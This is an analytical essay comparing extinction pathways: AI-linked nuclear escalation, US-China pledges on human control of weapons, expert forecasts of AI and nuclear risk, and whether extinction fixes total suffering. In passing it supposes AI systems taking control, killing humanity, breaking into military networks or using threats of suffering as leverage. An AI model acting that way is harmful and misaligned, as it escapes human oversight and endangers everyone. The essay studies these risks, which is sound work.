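A state might also start a war because it expected AI to give a rival lasting military dominance. Gizmodo, reporting on the RAND research, points out that periods when a new technology threatens an existing balance can be very dangerous. Before the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, for example, some prominent Americans argued for attacking it, or threatening to, while only the United States had the bomb.

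A rough calculation shows what would make such an attack tempting. Let D be the loss a state would suffer if its rival became dominant, q the chance of that happening if it does nothing, and R the loss it expects from striking first, mostly through retaliation. If the strike would certainly stop the rival, it looks worthwhile only when

qD > R

Suppose the leaders put D at 50 and R at 100. They should not strike even if they are sure the rival will become dominant. But if they believe AI has let them find nearly all the rival's weapons, they might lower R to 10, and a strike would look worthwhile once q passed 20%. Rivalry over AI is therefore much more dangerous if AI also makes leaders less confident that the rival could retaliate.

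Political language gives some grounds for concern. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) quotes Donald Trump saying that "whoever wins AI wins". In all of Payne's games about a shift in power, the models reasoned that they should act before the balance changed. This is weak evidence because at least some of their instructions warned that the opportunity might not come again.

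History suggests that leaders would be unlikely to act on this reasoning. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its four years of nuclear monopoly, even though it faced no risk of nuclear retaliation. To attack today, a government would have to be convinced that AI was about to give its rival a decisive and permanent advantage, and that bombing would prevent this even though researchers and copies of the software might survive. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the former American official Chris McGuire also says that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. He sees this as an obstacle to cooperation, but it also gives China less reason for a desperate attack.

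A state would probably try sabotage before nuclear weapons. But the target might not be able to tell a cyberattack on its data centres from the start of a wider war, especially if the attack spread to military networks. AI could help by quickly identifying the source and purpose of an attack, which would make retaliation against the wrong country less likely.

### Promises to keep people in control

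According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised, in some form, to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea.

The best-known promise came out of difficult talks between the United States and China. At a 2024 meeting in Switzerland, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Joe Biden and Xi Jinping still affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" in Lima that November, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's official summary made the same point, Dawn reported. *Η απειλή των πυρηνικών όπλων στα χρόνια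 της ΑΙ* (2025), an opinion article in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea, adds that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate and that Russia has opposed similar wording in international bodies.

The sentence covers only the final decision. Either country could use AI to detect missiles, track submarines or draft a president's options and still keep its promise. The promise therefore rules out an automated launch but does little to reduce the dangers described above.

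Trump and Xi broadened their governments' talks in 2026, agreeing in May to start a dialogue on AI and in September to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Neither arrangement is binding, and War on the Rocks notes that neither includes verification or enforcement. The dialogue had begun by 11 November, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Bessent also expected the countries to share ways of testing advanced models before release.

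After the leaders met again in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The agreement he described covers much more than nuclear weapons, but VOA did not find it in any written statement from the talks. At the same summit, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed in writing that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no timetable, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

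The incident channel may be the most useful of these steps. If an AI agent accidentally broke into a military network, a quick and believable explanation could stop the other side from treating the intrusion as an attack. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that news of any incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. The channel would work only if each government learned of the incident in time and the other believed its account.

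### Recovery after a war that AI helped to start

A nuclear war that began with an AI error would produce the same soot, hunger and fallout as any other nuclear war of the same size, so AI would affect the chance of war but not the survivors' prospects. In the earlier model of collapse and recovery, which uses invented probabilities, doubling the chance of collapse from 2% to 4% per century raises the risk of eventual extinction from 16% to 23%, but each collapse is still 95% likely to end in recovery. AI would lower the chance of recovery only if a system outlasted the war and stopped survivors from rebuilding. The AI warning systems and advisers discussed here probably could not run for long without human industry.

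## Which pathways do experts consider most likely?

Experts who compare the pathways usually rank AI above nuclear war as a cause of human extinction. They disagree more about which is more likely to kill a large share of humanity, and some put nuclear war first. They rank climate change well below AI, and almost no one gives a probability for a frozen Earth or a runaway greenhouse. Nearly all these estimates are personal judgements, and they often cover different outcomes and periods.

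### The main estimates

The best-known figures come from *The Precipice*, in which Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at about 1 in 6, with AI contributing the most. He meant his numbers to show only "the right order of magnitude". In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he said the risk from climate change had since fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, but he did not give a new set of numbers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*, notes that Ord's total is close to the result of a 2008 survey of risk specialists by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. It also mentions criticism that Ord's figures for climate change and engineered pandemics are too high.

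In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). It had 169 forecasters, according to the institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*. They included specialists in the various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The forecasters gave separate probabilities for a catastrophe, in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and for extinction, which the institute defined as a population below 5,000.

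The institute has since studied nuclear war and AI separately. Open Nuclear Network (2024) reports the nuclear results. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) last answered questions about catastrophic risk in May and June 2026. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of Bloomberg's reporting, gives the panel's overall figures.

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the group gathered its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. In 2019, Snyder-Beattie and co-authors calculated an upper limit on the risk of human extinction from natural hazards, based on how long humans have already survived.

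In the table, the figures for groups are medians.

| Pathway | Whose estimate | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | Sandberg and Bostrom's survey, 2008 | Extinction | Before 2100 | 19% |
| All causes | Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | 1 in 6 |
| AI | Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | 1 in 10 |
| AI | XPT, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | Experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% |
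| AI | XPT, 2022 | Over 10% of people die | By 2100 | Experts 12%, superforecasters 2.1% |
| AI | LEAP, 2026 | Over 10% of people die | By 2100 | Experts 5%, superforecasters 2.4% |
| AI | AI Impacts, answers from 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No limit | 10% |
| Nuclear war | Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Nuclear war | XPT, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | Experts 0.55%, superforecasters 0.074% |
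| Nuclear war | XPT, 2022 | Over 10% of people die | By 2100 | Experts 8%, superforecasters 4% |
| Nuclear war | Forecasting Research Institute, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths | Before 2045 | Experts 5%, superforecasters 1% |
| Engineered pandemics | Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | 1 in 30 |
| Climate change | Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | About 1 in 1,000 |
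| Natural hazards | Snyder-Beattie and co-authors, 2019 | Extinction | Each year | Below 1 in 870,000 |

Many of these rows are not comparable. Ord's figures for AI and the AI Impacts question both include futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. The tournament's extinction figures exclude those futures, as well as cases in which the population collapses this century and dies out in the next.

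### Why the order changes between catastrophe and extinction

The superforecasters of 2022 thought nuclear war about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, while the specialists thought AI 50% more likely than nuclear war, as the blog Wash Park Prophet (2023) points out. But both groups put AI first for extinction. The superforecasters' ranking reversed because the chance of extinction by a given pathway is a product:

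P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(extinction given a catastrophe)

Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* gives the superforecasters' median for AI as 2.1% for catastrophe and 0.38% for extinction. Dividing the second by the first implies that about 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction. For nuclear war, the same division gives about 1.9%. The two products are then

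AI: 2.1% × 18% ≈ 0.38%

Nuclear war: 4% × 1.9% ≈ 0.07%

By these median estimates, nuclear war is twice as likely as AI to kill more than a tenth of humanity but only a fifth as likely to kill nearly everyone. These ratios are rough because each divides one median by another, and different people may have given the two middle answers. They still fit the usual reasoning that soot from a nuclear war would eventually clear, while hostile AI systems might keep pursuing survivors.

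The 18% may be too high. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that an AI-driven process that could devastate the world's institutions would still need another mechanism to kill all the survivors. RAND's work on AI and extinction, described earlier, also found that such a mechanism would be immensely difficult to build. If only 2% of AI catastrophes ended in extinction, the estimated probability of extinction from AI would be 0.04%, and nuclear war would rank first for extinction too.

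How experts rank the pathways to mass death also depends on how fast AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports LEAP members' forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the fast one, it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks by then. The median expert gave AI a 2% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 in the slow scenario and 10% in the fast one. The median expert also attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI in the fast scenario but roughly 30% in the slow one, where nuclear war, pandemics and other causes made up the rest.

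### Natural hazards and extreme climates

Snyder-Beattie and co-authors used the survival record of the genus *Homo* to put an upper bound on the risk of extinction from natural hazards. If these hazards had a constant chance μ of causing extinction each year, the chance of surviving T years would be about e^(−μT). With μ at 1 in 870,000 and T at 2 million years, roughly the age of the genus, that chance is 10%. A much higher annual risk would make the long record hard to explain. Over a century, the bound is about 1 in 8,700, or 0.01%.

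Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risk, objects that this bound ignores how natural hazards would interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation, such as its reliance on power grids and international grain trade, which early humans did not have. His objection is stronger for collapse than for extinction, because survivors without modern systems would live much like earlier humans, who did survive. But a natural disaster could now also set off a nuclear war. If the true risk were ten times the bound, or about 0.1% per century, natural hazards would outrank nuclear war on the superforecasters' figures, but AI would still rank first.

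A natural disaster can also be fairly likely without posing much risk of extinction. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a congressionally required RAND review of six hazards, puts the chance of a supereruption at 6.7 in 100,000 per year, or about 0.7% per century. But Ó hÉigeartaigh reports that volcanologists doubt a single eruption could kill everyone. Asteroids about 3 km across, which could devastate the whole world, hit the Earth only about once every 10 million years.

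RAND put the probability of warming above 4 °C at less than 1% and called its possible effects catastrophic, but did not estimate how likely those effects would be to cause extinction. Experts usually rank climate change low as an extinction risk because even extreme warming would probably leave some regions habitable.

Such lists rarely include a snowball Earth or a runaway greenhouse. Both look extremely unlikely in the coming centuries according to the climate models described earlier, and asking more experts would add little to those results. But the ranking depends on the period, and a runaway greenhouse will become the most likely pathway if people are still living on Earth when the ageing Sun grows bright enough to cause one.

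Lists of dangers can also omit technologies that don't exist yet, which Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks may plausibly be the greatest direct risk of extinction. If he is right, AI may not be the most likely cause, even though it ranks above nuclear war.

### No past cases to check against

Nobody can test forecasts of human extinction against past results, as meteorologists can by checking whether it rains on 70% of the days for which they predicted a 70% chance. Ó hÉigeartaigh says researchers must "fumble in the dark" because humans differ so much from other species and there is no similar extinction to learn from. Superforecasters have a record of accuracy on questions about the next few months or years, but that accuracy may not carry over to the next seventy-five years.

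Even for nuclear war, history narrows the estimates only a little. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The chance of getting through those 81 years without a nuclear war would be 44% if the annual risk were 1%, and 92% if it were 0.1%. The record therefore favours the lower rate by only about two to one, although the chance of a nuclear war in the next century would be 63% at the higher rate and 10% at the lower. Willis and colleagues found published estimates of the chance of a nuclear war this century that ranged from negligible to more than 80%.

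Forecasts also vary between groups. The 2022 superforecasters gave a 1.8% chance that a nuclear catastrophe would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2050. In the 2024 study, another group gave only a 1% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The second event requires far fewer deaths, so it should be more likely, even with five fewer years in which to happen. The 2024 participants worked carefully, with the median expert or superforecaster spending nine hours on the surveys and writing about 4,200 words of explanation.

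Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling of catastrophic risk from AI, whereas they found the direct effects of nuclear weapons well understood. They called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain" and gave no number. AI could therefore move far up or down the ranking as evidence comes in, and the current lack of evidence does not make it less dangerous than nuclear war.

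### Who answers, and what people ask them

The AI Impacts median of 10% is double the 5% from its 2023 survey. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because some researchers gave very high answers. Across three versions of the question combined, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave at least 25%.

AI Impacts invited people at 19,874 email addresses and got 2,052 responses, about 10%. Of those who responded, 51% gave a 10% chance or more. The share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 5%, if none of the people who didn't respond would have given that answer, to about 95%, if all of them would have. It is probably far from both limits, but the response rate alone isn't enough to estimate it. According to Portfolio, the survey's authors think the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to.

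How respondents are selected can strongly affect the result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% among the audience before a Harvard event, compared with 16.2% among the researchers in the 2023 survey. The audience had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject, but the organisers had also reworded the question slightly, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys.

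Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the survey's questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust the method is because they misunderstand it.

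Wording affects some answers. In the latest survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the answer was 2098. The two outcomes differ a little, but hardly enough to explain a 56-year gap. Wording seems to have a smaller effect on answers about extinction. In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equally bad, depending on the question.

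Survey results also depend heavily on the question asked. In one survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This suggests that the AI Impacts figures overstate how much researchers worry about the danger when they haven't just been asked about it. It does not refute those figures, because a person can, without contradiction, give extinction a 10% chance and worry more from day to day about something else.

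Individual estimates are even harder to compare. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk at about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

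Experts and language models have both given estimates of 10%, but for different events. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, more than 270 experts gave a 10% chance that, without further safeguards, AI would kill more than a million people or cause over $100 billion in losses within five years, a far smaller disaster than extinction. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models, but these are weak support for the human estimates because the models learned from text in which people discuss those estimates.

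Ranking pathways by taking AI's probability from one survey and nuclear war's from another is unreliable, because AI researchers may take AI especially seriously and nuclear specialists may do the same for nuclear war. The tournament is more useful for ranking because the same groups estimated both risks.

### Disagreement that survived debate

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that specialists and superforecasters still disagreed with each other in most risk categories after the tournament's organisers put them in teams, had them exchange arguments and offered prizes for accuracy. The organisers had hoped that participants' views would converge.

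In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people, 11 who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. They estimated the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, which included a collapse that left the population below 1 million for at least a million years. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports estimates of 20% from the worried group and 0.12% from the sceptics, and weeks of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. The definition excluded scenarios in which AI systems took control but kept many people alive in a growing economy.

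These disagreements affect the estimated size of each risk more than the order. In the tournament, specialists gave AI about 5.5 times the extinction risk of nuclear war, and superforecasters gave it about 5 times. But the specialists' estimates for both risks were seven to eight times the superforecasters'. Someone who believed the specialists about nuclear war (0.55%) and the superforecasters about AI (0.38%) would rank nuclear war first. AI's higher ranking therefore depends on the assumption that both estimates err in the same direction.

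### Forecasters who underestimated AI

Forecasters have often expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. In the AI Impacts survey of 2016, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. By the end of 2024, that date had moved to 2042. A good forecast would not normally need to move 19 years in eight years. In 2022, the tournament's superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and its specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

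The LEAP panel may be repeating this mistake. According to Portfolio, its median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies. Those executives have a commercial reason to sound optimistic, but if they are right, the panel's 10% figure for a world of fast AI progress will reflect its members' beliefs better than their overall figure of 5%.

Combining the panel's slow-world and fast-world figures into one estimate would require a probability for each world, which the panel has not clearly given. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* noticed that members had instead predicted what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best match for reality. A member who is certain that 30% of the panel will choose the fast scenario is not giving that scenario a 30% chance of happening.

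Because the forecasters underestimated what AI can do, their estimates of its risk are probably too low, which would strengthen the case for ranking it above nuclear war. Both the optimists and the pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because society has less time to adapt. However, a forecaster could be wrong about the mathematics prize and still be right that people would keep AI systems under control.

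Faster AI progress could raise the risk of nuclear war as well, for example through false warnings, and forecasters would then have to decide whether to count such a war under AI or nuclear weapons. Some LEAP members thought AI was becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. For example, if AI errors were to start a quarter of the nuclear catastrophes in the superforecasters' 2022 estimate, counting those under AI would lower the estimate for nuclear war from 4% to 3% and raise the one for AI from 2.1% to 3.1%. AI would then rank first for catastrophe as well, even though the forecasters had not changed their views on how likely any event was.

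## Why might extinction fix the amount of suffering?

After human extinction nobody would be left to make choices, so no human choice could change how much suffering followed. If humanity survives, its later choices could make an enormous difference. This contrast suggests an argument:

1. Suffering that has already happened cannot change.
2. Once humans are gone, no human choice can add to the suffering that follows or reduce it.
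3. Extinction therefore settles the total amount of suffering, past and future.
4. Survival leaves the total open, because people might prevent most future suffering or cause it on an astronomical scale.

Nobody seems to have published the argument in exactly this form, but its parts are familiar. The claim that the past cannot change needs little defence. The draft Effective Altruism Forum post *Human extinction's impact on non-human animals remains largely underexplored* treats it as true by definition that humanity would not control the world after its own extinction. *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (Pettigrew, 2022) supports the claim that if humanity survives, its future might contain vast happiness or vast misery.

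At the low end of that range, people might one day relieve much of the suffering of wild animals, which extinction would prevent. At the high end, they might settle other star systems and create huge numbers of minds. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, puts the chance that space colonisation would cause more suffering than it prevents at about 70%. That figure ignores happiness. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* expects more happiness than suffering in the future but says the case is "not open-and-shut". Both views could be right, since a larger population could have more of each. The center's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* considers the worst s-risks much less likely than human extinction.

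### Determinate, bounded and known

The argument supports only the claim that extinction would "fix" the total amount of suffering by making it determinate, meaning that no later human choice could alter it. It doesn't establish that the total would be bounded, with a ceiling well below the suffering that a spacefaring civilisation could cause, or that people can estimate it today.

Suppose people send a thousand probes carrying microbes to lifeless planets and then die out. No later human choice can affect what evolves there, so the total amount of suffering is fixed. But nobody can estimate that total, and it could be very large, because animals might evolve on none of those planets or on hundreds of them, and might live there for billions of years.

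Even determinacy is a weaker claim than it sounds, because chance could still change the outcome. An asteroid could kill most animals a million years after the last human died, for example. Earlier human choices would also matter, since whoever launched the probes influenced everything that followed. Some suffering may already be beyond human influence. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) gives the example of astronomical suffering in a part of the universe that people can never reach. Human extinction would not affect that suffering, so the sums below leave it out.

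### Adding up the suffering

If humanity dies out, the total has four parts:

total = past suffering + suffering in the catastrophe + suffering of wild animals until the Earth is uninhabitable + suffering caused by successors

Successors are later beings with the kind of power humans have now. They could be AI systems, another intelligent species that evolves on Earth, or aliens who use the space humans leave.

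Suffering in the catastrophe depends on how people die. *Not all extinctions are equal* (Akova, 2026) separates the value of extinction from the value of the process that leads to it. The essay rates suffering as high if misaligned AI, a war or an asteroid kills everyone, but low if the last few people choose sterilisation and die without having children. These imagined cases show that two extinctions could leave the same world behind but differ greatly in suffering.

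Invented numbers can illustrate how human suffering in a catastrophe might compare with wild animal suffering. Let one unit be the suffering in an average year of human life. Suppose the catastrophe kills all 8 billion people and causes each of them 100 units of suffering, or 8 × 10¹¹ units in total. Suppose also that 10¹⁸ wild animals are alive at any time and that each suffers a millionth of a unit per year. Together they suffer 10¹² units a year, which is more than the catastrophe causes. Over a billion years, they suffer 10²¹ units, more than a billion times as much as people suffer in the catastrophe.

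Past suffering is large for the same reason. If similar numbers of animals lived throughout the past 500 million years, they suffered 5 × 10²⁰ units. Another billion years would triple the total. That would be terrible, but too little suffering to count as an s-risk.

The result depends on how many animals can suffer and how much each one does, as the table shows.

| Animals that can suffer | Suffering of each per year | Wild-animal suffering over a billion years | Compared with the catastrophe |
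|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | A millionth of a unit | 10²¹ units | 1.25 billion times as much |
| 10¹⁸ | A trillionth of a unit | 10¹⁵ units | 1,250 times as much |
| 10¹³ | A thousandth of a unit | 10¹⁹ units | 12.5 million times as much |
| 10¹³ | A trillionth of a unit | 10¹⁰ units | One-eightieth as much |

Wild animals account for most suffering unless few of them can suffer and each suffers very little. But the draft post describes a view on which suffering in different individuals does not add up, so what matters is how badly the worst-off individual suffers. Some animals in factory farms and laboratories may suffer more intensely than any others, so someone who holds this view might care more about those places, which would disappear with humanity, than about the number of insects.

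### Which animals suffer?

10¹⁸ is among the higher estimates of how many sentient animals (those able to feel things such as pain) are alive at any time. The draft post takes it from Tomasik and Stijn Bruers. It gives little or no weight to the smallest animals, such as mites and nematode worms, which could be many times more numerous.

Baumann says that wild animals make up the vast majority of sentient beings on Earth and face hunger, injury, disease and predators. The dispute is mostly about invertebrates. *Long-Run Human Impact On Wild Animal Suffering* says that most people give insects essentially no moral weight and that this is badly wrong. If insects feel nothing, the number of animals that matter falls by several orders of magnitude. If they do feel pain, nobody knows how it compares with a person's, so the "millionth of a unit" in the example could be wrong by a huge factor in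 either direction.

Wild animals would also suffer if humanity survived, so how extinction would affect wild-animal suffering depends on how people change animal numbers. *Long-Run Human Impact On Wild Animal Suffering* claims that human activity has reduced the number of insects by quadrillions. The draft post cites a very cautious estimate by Tomasik that people have reduced wild-animal suffering by perhaps 5% or 10%. If the number of animals rose by 5% after human extinction and stayed there for a billion years, the extra suffering in the example would be 5 × 10¹⁹ units, over 60 million times the suffering in the catastrophe.

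But the change could go the other way. Fishing may have increased the number of fish, perhaps because people catch the larger fish that eat smaller ones. A world without people might also have more large animals, which need not mean more animals overall. The draft post reports finding no good estimates of whether human activity raises or lowers the numbers of mites and other tiny creatures.

### How long could wild animals survive?

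As the Sun brightens, it could kill land plants by making the Earth too hot for them, or by speeding up weathering until the air contains too little carbon dioxide for photosynthesis. Most animals would die out with the plants.

Most studies have estimated that land plants will last about another billion years. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) argues that they will last longer, because recent data suggest that weathering responds only weakly to temperature. In that case, heat would kill plants before a lack of carbon dioxide did. The paper also raises the temperature limit for land plants to 65 °C, and concludes that complex life on land might last until the moist or runaway greenhouse begins.

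*Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (2026) tested these ideas with a three-dimensional climate model. It estimates that plants could last at most about 1.86 billion years, or 1.68 billion if they can't survive above 50 °C. The maximum falls to 1.35 billion if weathering responds strongly to temperature and plants need at least 10 parts per million of carbon dioxide. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) adds reactions between seawater and the seafloor, which could remove more carbon dioxide and shorten these times, but still finds that plants will likely last at least a billion years.

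All these figures are for plants. Animals would probably disappear sooner, since few can live at 50 °C, let alone 65 °C, though evolution might produce hardier species. The draft post says only that the Earth could stay habitable for animals for hundreds of millions of years. But the estimates for plants differ by less than a factor of two, while those for animal suffering could differ by a factor of millions. Better climate models would therefore do little to reduce the uncertainty about total suffering.

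### What each pathway would leave behind

The table applies the distinction to each pathway, leaving aside new intelligent species and aliens for now.

| Outcome | Wild animals | Successors | Determinate? | Bounded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war kills everyone | Most kinds survive | None | Yes | Yes |
| A snowball Earth kills everyone | Very few for millions of years | None | Yes | Yes |
| A runaway greenhouse kills everyone | None | None | Yes | Yes |
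| AI systems kill everyone and spread into space | Perhaps none | AI systems | Yes, as far as human choices go | No |
| AI systems kill everyone and then break down | Probably survive | None for long | Yes | Yes |
| Society collapses for good, with survivors | Survive | None | No | Yes |

A nuclear war that killed every human would leave most of nature in place. A severe nuclear winter could drive many other species to extinction, but the surviving species would have hundreds of millions of years to evolve and multiply. The war would therefore hardly shorten the time during which animals suffer. An engineered pandemic that infected only people would change nature even less.

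A snowball Earth would remove most animal life for a long time, especially on land. But even a freeze as long as the Sturtian would last only 5.6% of a billion years, so it would reduce wild-animal suffering over that period by about the same percentage if animals quickly became numerous again afterwards. Suffering would fall much further if the freeze killed every animal, because new ones might not evolve before the Sun made the Earth too hot.

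A runaway greenhouse would come closest to fixing the total amount of suffering in every sense, because the total would include only suffering before and during the catastrophe. Severe warming or a hothouse Earth would not do this, because although many species would die out, others would spread into places that suited them.

An irreversible collapse would leave the amount of suffering less fixed than extinction would, because people would still be making choices. Suppose that 500 million people lived without industry for a billion years. In the example's units, they would suffer about 5 × 10¹⁷ units, or 0.05% as much as wild animals. But if their hunting and land clearing changed wild-animal suffering by 1%, the total would change by 10¹⁹ units, 20 times their own suffering. Total suffering would still be bounded, because people without industry could not settle other planets, but only if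 the collapse really was irreversible, which nobody could know at the time. If the survivors' descendants rebuilt industry after 5,000 years, the full range of futures would be possible again.

### AI successors

If AI systems replaced all animal life and felt nothing themselves, suffering would be zero for as long as they stayed in control. The draft post mentions this possibility and says Yudkowsky's account of AI catastrophe implies the end of all animal sentience.

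Tomasik doubts that extinction would end all suffering. Even an AI system whose only goal was to make paperclips would need scientists, engineers and robots, and some of these might be sentient. It might experiment on living creatures or run simulations of evolution on other planets to learn where aliens live. It might also use what he calls suffering subroutines, parts of a program that work enough like pain in a brain to count as suffering. Baumann suggests that these might be common because learning machines, like animals that evolved to learn from pain, might learn more efficiently from negative signals.

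AI systems could also cause suffering on purpose. Baumann warns that agents in a conflict might threaten to create suffering to make the other side yield. Several AI systems that shared power after human extinction could make such threats, even if none of them had suffering as a goal in itself.

This part of the total could be far larger than the others because so much energy is available. AI systems that captured all of the Sun's light would have about two billion times as much energy as the Earth now receives. Even if they caused only a thousandth as much suffering per unit of energy as nature does, they would cause as much in 500 years as wild animals would experience in a billion. They might then do the same at other stars.

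Nobody knows whether computers can suffer, so the amount of suffering could be zero. But human extinction would not limit the total if AI systems took control. Nor would it fix the total, because machines would make the choices that humans no longer could. People's last real influence would be over how they designed the AI systems before those systems took control.

### Could another intelligent species evolve?

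If another species built a technological civilisation, it might farm animals or settle space, and the total amount of suffering would no longer be fixed. The German philosopher Eduard von Hartmann raised this objection in 1869, arguing that human extinction would not end suffering because another self-conscious species would eventually evolve on Earth.

The case against Hartmann starts from a coincidence that the physicist Brandon Carter noticed in 1983. Humans appeared roughly halfway through the Sun's 10-billion-year lifetime, yet Carter saw no reason why the time evolution takes should be related to the lifetime of a star. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, people should find themselves on a younger planet. If it usually takes far longer, almost every planet runs out of time, and on the rare planets where intelligence does evolve, it tends to evolve late. Carter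 therefore concluded that human evolution had included one or more "hard steps", which *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), his later article, defines as steps "against the odds within the allowed time".

The mathematics is simple if the steps are equally hard. Given that all n of them happen within a habitable period T, the chance that they have happened by time t is

(t / T)ⁿ

On average, the last step then happens at nT / (n + 1). One hard step would put humans halfway through the period, and four would put them 80% of the way through. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may have 1.0 to 1.9 billion habitable years left, so humans appeared 70–82% of the way through. That fits about two to five hard steps. Popular candidates for these steps are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans.

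Evolution would not have to repeat most of these steps after a nuclear war. Plants, complex cells and animals would still exist, and only human-like intelligence would be missing. If that last step is hard, it would probably not happen again in the time left. A catastrophe that killed every animal would make a second civilisation much less likely, because evolution would have to repeat two steps. The gaps between the five candidate steps average 0.84 billion years, which is close to some estimates of the time left.

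*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) proposes that there may have been no hard steps. Humans may have appeared late because the Earth was unsuitable for them for most of its history. The air has reliably had enough oxygen for people to live in for only about the last 400 million years, or 9% of the Earth's history. Lighting and sustaining a fire in the open takes at least 88% of today's oxygen level, so earlier species could not have built an industry based on combustion.

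They also question whether a step that seems to have happened only once must be improbable. Other examples may have died out without leaving a trace. Or the first species to take the step may have stopped others from following, by competing with them or changing the environment, as humans may have done to Neanderthals. In that case, human extinction would remove the obstacle. Crows and octopuses use tools, which suggests that some foundations of intelligence are widespread, though neither has come close to building machines.

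Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved hard steps. Their explanation also requires the rise in oxygen to have been likely, and if it was unlikely, a version of Carter's argument still holds. But how likely it was matters less for the Earth after human extinction, because the oxygen is already there.

Any estimate of the chance depends mainly on the average wait. If intelligence has the same chance of evolving each year, with an average wait of m years, the chance that it evolves within L years is

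1 − e^(−L/m)

*Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?* applies this to an asteroid impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs. It doubles the 66 million years since that impact, to allow for other mass extinctions, and so assumes an average wait of 132 million years for an equally capable species to evolve. With a billion habitable years left, the chance that none evolves is 0.05%.

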